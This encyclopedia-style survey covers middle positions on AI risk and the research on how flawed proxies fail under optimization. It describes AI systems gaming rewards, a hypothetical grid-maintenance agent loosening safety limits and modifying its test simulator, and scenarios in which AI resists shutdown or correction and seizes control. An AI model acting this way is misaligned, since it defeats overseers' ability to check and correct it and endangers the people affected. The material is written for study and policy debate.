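# Middle positions on AI risk: growing harm from flawed proxies without sudden catastrophe

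## What the middle positions claim

People who hold middle positions on artificial intelligence (AI) risk expect the harm from building AI systems around imperfect measures of success to grow as the systems become more capable, but they do not expect a sudden catastrophe. They disagree about much else. Some foresee decades of inequality and weakened public trust, which governments can address. Others think people could slowly and permanently lose control of their own societies.

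### Proxies and what goes wrong with them

Developers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI system, so they choose something they can count, called a proxy, and train the system to increase it. The proxy only approximates the true objective, which is what the designers, the users or the affected people actually want. Proxy exploitation means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the true objective. Researchers usually call this reward hacking when the proxy is a training reward or a test score. Optimization pressure on the proxy is how hard the system searches for high scores, and it increases with more training, more samples or greater capability.

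OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard illustration, which comes from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough when they included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its score averaged about 20 percent above that of human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went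 the wrong way along the track.

Nothing in the program had malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) traced the behaviour to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it can learn before it first succeeds. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", which roughly means that the bonus for each move equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. Under that rule, a boat that circles gets no net bonus, because it loses on one half of the circle whatever it gained on the other. But a target that reappears gives its reward again on every lap, so circling can earn more reward than racing.

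Clark and Amodei concluded from the boat that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. This often works well, but it sometimes leads to actions that nobody wanted, which could be dangerous outside a game.

A more extreme idea is perverse instantiation, which means fulfilling a stated goal literally but in a way that the people who set it would reject. The examples are imaginary. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, summarizes one in which someone asks an AI to make people smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of making them happy. Bostrom argues that such an intelligent machine would understand what the person meant, but would have no reason to act differently because its goal is the smiles.

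The best-known case is the paperclip maximizer, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and gives it the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it turns the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Atoosa Kasirzadeh explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources. The machine might therefore kill humans to stop them from switching it off, or use their bodies as material.

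The boat and the paperclip machine both score highly on a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. But the boat's agent could not act outside its game, and the researchers could retrain it whenever they liked. The argument is about whether that remains true of more capable systems.

### The abrupt view and the dismissive view

On the abrupt view, a sufficiently capable system optimizing a flawed goal would cause sudden, unrecoverable catastrophe. Bostrom suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the first superintelligence could probably block anyone who tried to interfere with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, restated the case for modern machine learning in *The Problem* (2025). *The Problem* argues that training tends to leave a system pursuing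 unpredictable proxies of the training target, much as evolution left humans with a taste for sugar and fat that tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. A system that plans well over long periods will then treat attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles. Because many of these problems do not appear in weaker systems, developers must solve them on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". MIRI considers the inability to reliably instil any chosen goal, good or bad, a deeper difficulty than literal wish-granting. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively and soon. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the book, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, reaches a similar conclusion, that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman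 AI.

The dismissive view is that proxy exploitation is an ordinary engineering defect that needs no special concern as AI grows more capable. A system that games its targets is a bad product, and its makers have strong commercial reasons to fix it. This view has some support, since Clark and Amodei could readily name several plausible remedies for their boat. The agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its behaviour, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or developers could train it on many similar games, from which it might infer that finishing usually matters. But Clark and Amodei were more cautious than the dismissive view. They warned, for example, that an agent trained on games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might apply that lesson in a setting where leaving the road does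 serious harm.

### Three forms of harm

Most writers who hold middle positions expect flawed proxies to do more harm as AI improves, and most doubt that the result will look like the paperclip story. They predict three kinds of harm.

Chronic misallocation is a lasting diversion of money, attention or care toward what the proxy counts and away from what it omits. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses policing as an example in *What failure looks like* (2019). Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. A police force judged only on reported crime can improve its figures by making complaints harder to file, and officers' time will drift toward whatever the figures record. Because the figures look good, nobody notices the problem. Christiano worries that machine learning makes this worse, because it lets people search through an enormous number of strategies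 for achieving goals they can measure and helps much less with goals they cannot.

A correctable accident does damage, but people notice it, contain it and repair the fault before the damage becomes irreversible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which presents AI as "normal technology". The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of the inputs used to train it was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so part of its apparent accuracy came from diagnoses that doctors had already made. This made the test score a poor proxy for early warning. Once someone has traced a fault like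 this, the repair is fairly clear. Developers can remove the input and test the tool again on patients not yet diagnosed.

Gradual erosion is a slow loss of human influence, or of values that nobody measures, through steps that each look acceptable. A shopper who buys whatever a recommendation system lists first has sensibly handed over a small decision, and so has a manager who lets software choose whom to interview. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) mention both kinds of choice in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They note that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US economic output and that individual people still make most of the decisions behind economic activity. If people hand over enough of those decisions, the economy may stop responding to what they want.

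These groups overlap. In Christiano's account, the police go from producing flattering statistics to hiding failures and manipulating citizens. By then, the people who might have corrected the proxy can no longer see what is wrong with it, so a fixable misallocation has become a loss of control.

### How fast the harm arrives, and whether anyone can undo it

Slow harm leaves time for notice and repair, but it is not necessarily mild, because the speed of a harm does not determine whether it can be reversed. The Flash Crash of 2010, a plunge in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, happened very quickly and led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor also recall industries, such as mining and meatpacking, in which the danger lasted for decades and still proved fixable. Companies in these industries neglected safety until regulation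 forced them to bear the costs.

Harm can also be slow and permanent. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, and that any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he compared advanced AI to a workforce of 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. He argued that by then people would have no alternative to the system, and it would be powerful enough to stop anyone who wanted to reverse the change. Even Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a quiet form of irreversible loss, a false utopia that people might now judge desirable but from which things essential to human flourishing have disappeared for good.

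Differing definitions add to the confusion. Kasirzadeh defines existential risks as possible outcomes in which humanity goes extinct or its potential to thrive declines beyond recovery, whether quickly or slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, which makes a slow existential catastrophe almost a contradiction in terms.

"Slow" is ambiguous, since a long build-up can end suddenly. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. In the second half of Christiano's post, systems gain influence by being useful, then stop cooperating once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. The build-up may also be short. In the comments, Christiano wrote that the period in which people lose the ability to steer could look brief to an onlooker, and that an AI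 takeover by force might follow in about a year.

Readers had taken Christiano's slow scenario to be the gentle one. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that Christiano's wording hid the likelihood of AI systems seizing military power, and pointed to a Vox article that had presented the first half of the post as a story of human irrelevance without extinction. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. So if people fail to solve the problem, his scenario ends rather close to where the sudden-catastrophe view does. But his median expectation was that people would get AI systems to do what their operators intend well enough to avoid catastrophe.

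Shulman also suspected that intermediate outcomes are unstable, an objection that applies to any middle position. People who still have fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and reverse earlier damage, while people who can no longer reverse the damage would go on to lose nearly everything. If he is right, a society can pass through chronic misallocation but is unlikely to stay there.

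### Where the main authors stand

Another group of writers disputes a different assumption of the abrupt view, that a more capable system will pursue its goal more single-mindedly. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, and his co-authors suspect that greater capability often makes behaviour less consistent, and have tested this idea by splitting models' errors into a systematic part and a random part. An inconsistent system can still do damage, but its failures would resemble industrial accidents more than a planned takeover, and developers would have many earlier failures to learn from.

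The table sets these positions beside two versions of the abrupt view.

| Author | What they accept about proxies | Expected form of harm | How fast | Whether anyone can undo it, and the end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Proxies come apart from what people care about as optimization strengthens; patches work for a while | Measurable goals steer society; influence-seeking systems may then break away | Gradual at first, perhaps over only a few years; possibly a sudden end | If alignment fails, no: people permanently lose influence. His median outcome avoids this |
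| Kulveit and colleagues | AI follows society's existing bad incentives more effectively than people do | People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state | Gradual, with no jump in capability required | Effectively no; could be existential |
| Kasirzadeh | Flawed goals are one source of risk among many; her hypothesis does not depend on them | Manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks and other harms weaken institutions | Slow build-up, then a trigger | Repairable early on; the end state is unrecoverable collapse |
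| Narayanan and Kapoor | Training on a single objective invites gaming, but makes agents ineffective more than dangerous | Accidents, and systemic harms such as inequality and lost trust | Decades | Largely yes, through regulation and resilience; serious, but unlikely to be existential |
| Sohl-Dickstein and co-authors | Objectives can be wrong, but capable systems may not pursue any goal consistently | Erratic failures, like industrial accidents | Scattered, and visible throughout development | Mostly yes; damage without a takeover |
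| Bostrom | A superintelligence may carry out a badly chosen goal to the letter | It turns all resources to that goal | Possibly days from human-level AI to superintelligence | No; extinction or a permanent false utopia |
| MIRI, in *The Problem* | Training instils unpredictable proxies that fail as intelligence grows | A superintelligence removes humans as obstacles | Rapid once AI reaches human level | No; extinction |

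Among the middle positions, those of Narayanan and Kapoor and of Kulveit and colleagues are the furthest apart, although both describe organizations following bad incentives with better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor list job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because they come from people using AI to advance their own interests. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if living standards held up. In the worst case, they think, people could no longer secure basic necessities. Much of the disagreement is about whether economies and states will keep needing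 people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to shift toward specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that institutions have served people largely because they depended on human labour and thought, and that AI could end that dependence.

A reader could still consistently accept both pairs of claims. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, give no probabilities and leave military AI aside, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that there is a substantial risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of a paperclip-style disaster speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question.

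"Middle positions" is a convenient label for this group, which none of these authors calls a school. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their shift of emphasis roughly matches Kasirzadeh's, but they say her account relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry about the current path of capitalism. Kasirzadeh describes a society that grows fragile and collapses, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, allows for an economy that keeps growing and looks healthy by the usual measures while the people in it have less and less say over what it produces.

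## How the loss from a flawed proxy grows with optimization

As a system optimizes a flawed proxy harder, the results might get worse gradually, so that people notice and stop in time. Or the proxy might work well until it fails badly. Researchers have built mathematical models of both patterns, and the models differ in a few assumptions. In some of the models, the loss grows without limit even when it grows smoothly.

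### The over-optimization curve

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimize the chatbot to score well on those predictions, using the reward model as a proxy for what people actually prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can push this optimization before the answers get worse.

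Human judgements are expensive to collect in large numbers, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judges. They treated its score, called the "gold" score, as the true objective. They used this model to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of those choices, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. They could then track both the gold score and the proxy score from the smaller models.

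The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization. Gao and colleagues quantified this strength with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the answers before and after optimization, so it is zero when nothing has changed and grows as optimization favours answers that the original model would rarely have produced. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance, so the researchers used its square root, $d$.

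If the starting level counts as zero, the gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that improvement. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The gain is 0.9 at $d = 1$, peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$, then falls to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and zero at $d = 10$. Past that point, the optimized system gives worse answers than the original one. The curve is almost flat near the top, so a developer who stops slightly too early or too late loses little. The gain is still 2.4 at $d = 4$ and $d = 6$.

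Those coefficients are round numbers chosen for illustration. Reaching $d = 5$ through best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers to each question, whereas the largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000, a $d$ of about 3.2. They did observe gold scores that rose and then fell. They settled on the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results of the larger test, so it does more than fit the data used to choose it. But it has been tested only over that range, and gold scores could still fall suddenly at larger values of $d$.

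For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The decline is gentler because the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice. But reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so $d$ is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Gold scores improved when the proxy reward models were larger or trained on more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This is some evidence against the idea that greater capability alone makes proxy exploitation worse, though it comes from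 only two model sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit the results from these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not remove the overoptimization.

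*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. With $M$ comparisons in the data and a KL divergence of $K$, performance grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, $\log M$ or $K$. Under this formula, optimization improves performance until $K$ reaches $\log M$, and then performance levels off. Ignoring constants, each additional useful unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as much data. The formula fit experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very closely. The 2022 curve turns downward instead of leveling off, but neither curve drops suddenly.

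### Stopping before the peak

A developer would want to stop optimizing at the top of a curve like this, but sees only the proxy score, which keeps going up. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a rule for when to stop that works without seeing the true objective. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

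The researchers first checked how common the problem is. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent must cross, and paired each true reward with ten proxies at varying distances from it. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. In the rest, even full optimization of a flawed proxy did not produce such a drop. The exact percentage depends on how the researchers sampled environments and proxies, so it does not carry over to other systems.

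Their explanation is geometric. They describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible strategies together form a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction of travel through it. Suppose a walker wants to go north but has a compass that points north-east. On open ground, every step takes her further north. Then she reaches a fence that runs east-south-east. If she keeps following the compass as closely as the fence allows, she moves along the fence and drifts south. Similarly, optimizing a proxy less than 90 degrees away from the true reward increases the true reward until the optimizer reaches a limit on what is possible. At each new limit, the true reward may start to fall. The change from rising to falling can be abrupt, but the loss then accumulates step by step.

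The stopping rule follows from this picture and requires an upper bound, $\theta$, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The developer should stop optimizing when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible rate. With a bound of 30 degrees, for example, the developer stops when the gain falls below half that rate. In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop in true reward.

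Stopping early also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle the developer assumes, including many that would have continued to rise. If the real angle is larger than that, the system can do as badly as one with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. Early stopping therefore works well when people know roughly how wrong their proxy could be, but they tend not to know this about a new kind of system.

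### Omitted goods and limited resources

The reward models above were meant to measure everything people care about, but they made errors. A proxy can also leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. People care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot is given a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy for as long as it can.

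If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little more of an omitted attribute, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, overall value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes the designers pick. Overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends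 up at about 14, which is a serious loss but not a catastrophe.

Whether such a loss has a limit depends on how people value the things the proxy leaves out. Suppose a society starts with 12 units of resources, 4 in each of three goods, and the proxy counts only the first two goods. The optimizer moves resources out of the third good until the split is 6, 6 and 0. The table shows this shift under three assumptions about what people value.

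| Split of the 12 units | Proxy score | Value as a plain sum | Value as a sum of square roots | Value as a sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 12 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 10 | 12 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 11 | 12 | 5.69 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 11.9 | 12 | 5.19 | 1.26 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 11.99 | 12 | 5.00 | −1.02 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 12 | 4.90 | Falls without limit |

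The columns differ in substitutability, meaning how far more of one good can make up for less of another. More books can make up for fewer films, but not for a lack of drinking water. Under the plain sum, the three goods are perfect substitutes, so the flawed proxy does no harm. Under the square roots, people lose about 18 percent of the value they started with, but growth could restore it. If the same optimizer expanded the economy from 12 units to 18 and split them 9, 9 and 0, value would return to 6. Under the logarithms, no amount of growth in the first two goods compensates for losing the third completely.

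The logarithm column also shows how a smooth loss can surprise people. Raising the proxy score from 8 to 10 lowers value by only a quarter of a point, but raising it from 11.9 to 11.99 lowers value by more than two points. Someone watching the proxy would see progress slowing and might conclude that little was still changing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited loss in their model. For any level of value, however low, optimizing the proxy will take people below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute if and only if the possible states above each level of value form a compact set. Roughly, that means people can't stay above the level while any attribute rises or falls without limit. The plain sum of the attributes fails this test, because an equal rise in one attribute offsets any fall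 in another.

In practice, the loss depends heavily on how far the omitted third good can fall. If something keeps it from dropping below 1 unit, the loss under the logarithms stops at 3.41. Such a floor can therefore turn an unlimited loss into chronic misallocation, even though the proxy is as flawed as before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person change the proxy at regular intervals, after looking at how the robot has allocated resources so far. In theory this leaves people better off, even under adversarial assumptions about how the robot behaves between revisions. In the example with three goods, a person who sees the split reach 5, 5 and 2 can issue a new proxy that counts the third good. They found that people can also gain if the robot's reward accounts for the whole state of the world, which supports proposals to penalize side effects. But revising the proxy works only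 if the person notices a shortage of something the proxy does not record before the shortage becomes severe, and the model assumes that the person will.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too narrow a range of proxies, since a proxy might respond to everything people care about and still be too simple. The paper then studies proxies that count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

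A proxy that increases with every attribute rules out pure waste. An optimizer that follows it will end up on the frontier of what is possible, where more of one attribute means less of another. But some points on the frontier can be very bad. For any point on it, however little people value that point, some proxy of this kind ranks it highest. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the system may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

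They also show that a proxy can be almost exactly right in almost every situation and still rank the worst possible situation highest. Such a proxy exists however strict an accuracy guarantee training provides. To build one, they take people's true values and add a very narrow spike at the worst point. In their railway example, two trains approach a junction where an AI system controls the switches. The system agrees with people about the value of three of the four possible settings, but it gives the top score to the fourth, in which the trains collide.

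A spike like this does little harm under weak optimization because the system rarely finds it, but under strong enough optimization the system finds nothing else. So in theory, a proxy can look excellent and still fail completely. But Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They don't address how often training would produce one, and they describe their construction as "not particularly natural".

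### Rare errors and heavy tails

The chance of a sudden failure depends largely on how a proxy's errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues analyze the mildest case, in which the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing a higher proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality, so more optimization always helps. Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of this kind could not be the whole explanation, because the gold scores in the experiments eventually fell.

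Optimization can become useless or harmful when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that compares the tail of the errors with the tail of the true objective. In what researchers call the benign regime, the true objective has the heavier tail, and optimization remains useful because the highest scores mostly belong to outcomes that really are exceptional. As the errors' tail becomes heavier by comparison, the correlation between the proxy and the true objective weakens among the top scorers. It falls to zero in the weak regime, where further optimization is useless, and turns negative in the strong regime, where further optimization does harm, in some cases without limit.

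The loss from a flawed proxy can grow quickly. Suppose one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in a scoring program, which then gives it a higher score than any honest answer could get. Best-of-10 sampling selects a faulty answer for about one question in 1,000, and best-of-100 for about one in 100. With 10,000 samples, a faulty answer is chosen 63 percent of the time, and with 100,000, almost always. Developers who had tested only up to best-of-100 would have seen steady improvement. Almost all of the change occurs between a $d$ of about 1.9 and one of about 3.2 on the scale that Gao and colleagues used. The developers lose only the gains from optimization if faulty answers are of ordinary quality, but if those answers tend to be harmful, the system becomes harmful too.

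Maier and colleagues think the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, so a proxy leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and errors can become very large along any of them. Because nobody can write down the true objective, the breaking point can't be worked out in advance. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimization that doesn't depend on first seeing signs of trouble.

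The point about not knowing the breaking point is persuasive. The claim about the default is weaker, because people who can't measure the tail of a proxy's errors can't show that it is heavy either, and the underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The loss can also grow without limit only if outcomes can get worse without limit. A summary of a news article can be useless or misleading, but the harm it can do is limited, while an agent with access to a power grid could do much more. The same proxy might therefore be fairly safe in one use and dangerous in another.

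### Sudden changes in behaviour

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found abrupt failures in trained systems, although in simulations. Their four environments were road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments. Some gave a goal too little weight, some replaced it with a related quantity, and some measured only part of the system. They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, varying the parameter count by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward.

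For five of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, the drop came with what the researchers call a phase transition, in which agents above a certain size suddenly adopt a different kind of strategy.

The clearest case involves cars joining a motorway. The true objective was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents, which controlled some of the cars, learned to merge in a way that slightly slowed the traffic already on the road. Larger agents learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept moving quickly, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress. A researcher who had tested only the smaller agents would have had no reason to expect this.

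In the epidemic simulation, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed many cases. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but risked public anger over rules that seemed pointless. Readers who give little weight to political cost might prefer the larger agents' policy.

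The diabetes case had no phase transition. Larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk by giving more insulin, but the true objective was to keep the patient's costs down. The extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented at the prices Pan and colleagues used, which were $1,350 for a visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Four of the nine proxies caused no drop in true reward. In one version of Riverraid, for example, the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and the better pilots trained on it also scored more points in the ordinary game.

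Past agreement between a proxy and the true objective offered little protection. Agents exploited the proxy even though the two were strongly correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector they tried scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose larger language model exploited its reward model no more than the smaller one did. The difference may come from how each experiment optimized the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the developers set the amount of search by choosing n. In the traffic simulation, the larger agent could find a strategy the smaller one had missed. If so, capability matters most where a system can discover new ways of acting, which is more typical of agents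 than of chatbots that answer one question at a time.

Behaviour changed abruptly with the size of the agent, but this does not mean that any one agent changed suddenly while in use. An organization would meet the change when it replaced one version of a system with the next, and it could often go back to the old version. The harm was also limited, because the simulated cars could only hold up traffic. So phase transitions are a reason to doubt that people will see proxy failures coming, but not necessarily to doubt that people can correct them.

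### A theorem about catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest mathematical case that capable systems with flawed objectives fail badly. The paper considers consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The paper's theorem does not cover objectives that reward an agent for imitating human actions.

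Their definition of catastrophe compares an uninformed policy with an uninformed goal. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, leaving the world as it was. The researchers call the best result that such an uninformed policy can achieve the contemporary value, $V_0$. A superintelligent robot given a random goal, unrelated to what people want, will pursue it with great skill and may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The best expected result from optimizing an uninformed goal is the primordial value, $\overline{V}$, which the researchers assume is far below $V_0$. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, $V^\dagger$, that lies between $\overline{V}$ and $V_0$.

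This definition is broad. If the threshold is close to $V_0$, any result worse than having a system that does nothing useful counts as a catastrophe. If the threshold is close to $\overline{V}$, "catastrophe" has roughly its ordinary meaning. The theorem alone does not show that people die or that they can't recover.

The theorem concerns how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely optimize it. If the agent's expected performance is to stay above the threshold, the information that the proxy reward $\hat{r}$ carries about the true reward $r^*$ must satisfy

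$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. $D$ is a KL divergence that compares the threshold with the results of optimizing an uninformed goal. Roughly, $D$ grows with the number of bits a designer needs to specify a single safe outcome. But the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need a long list of safe alternatives, with roughly $1/p$ entries.

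Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. An outcome here is the entire record of what happens afterwards, and they suggest that describing one might take terabytes of data. A list of alternatives might need millions or billions of such descriptions, so it would be impossible to supply. In the failure they describe, the objective rewards the agent for reducing power cuts and for passing simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the grid open to a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid this trick once somebody had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

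The condition can be easy or hard to meet, depending on its inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the comparison value for an uninformed goal is 0.01, and the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. $D$ is then about 2.3 bits, and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. In this case the bound is easy to meet, though meeting it would not guarantee safety. It becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among possible outcomes, or if each of them is extraordinarily unlikely to be available. Marklund and colleagues give reasons to expect both in complex environments but have not measured either.

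They also assume that no one can infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. Real preferences have much more structure. Someone who learns that people dislike blackouts in January can infer that people also dislike them in February. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, but the values of different groups remain unrelated. The researchers argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so the designer still needs a long list of groups. But an agent that learns broad principles would also generalize between groups. The researchers leave this to future work, though it is the case that matters most for systems that have learned from vast amounts of human writing.

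Their result on limited capability, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to harmless, uninformed behaviour, so a larger penalty means less optimization pressure. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some amount of pressure will produce a better result than $V_0$. So a system that would cause a catastrophe under full pressure can be useful under less, much as in the curve from 2022. The theorem shows that such a level of pressure exists, but not how to find it or how much of the potential benefit is lost by limiting the pressure.

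### Fixed objectives and revised ones

Both halves of this result assume that the designer specifies the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. The catastrophic half also assumes that the agent knows its environment and picks the best policy for the proxy. Most current AI systems do neither. Developers usually train a model for a limited time, then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly optimizing anything once it is in use. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were, and the paper leaves open when frozen systems are safe. If Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors are right that capable systems often act inconsistently, the assumption of a perfect optimizer is even less realistic.

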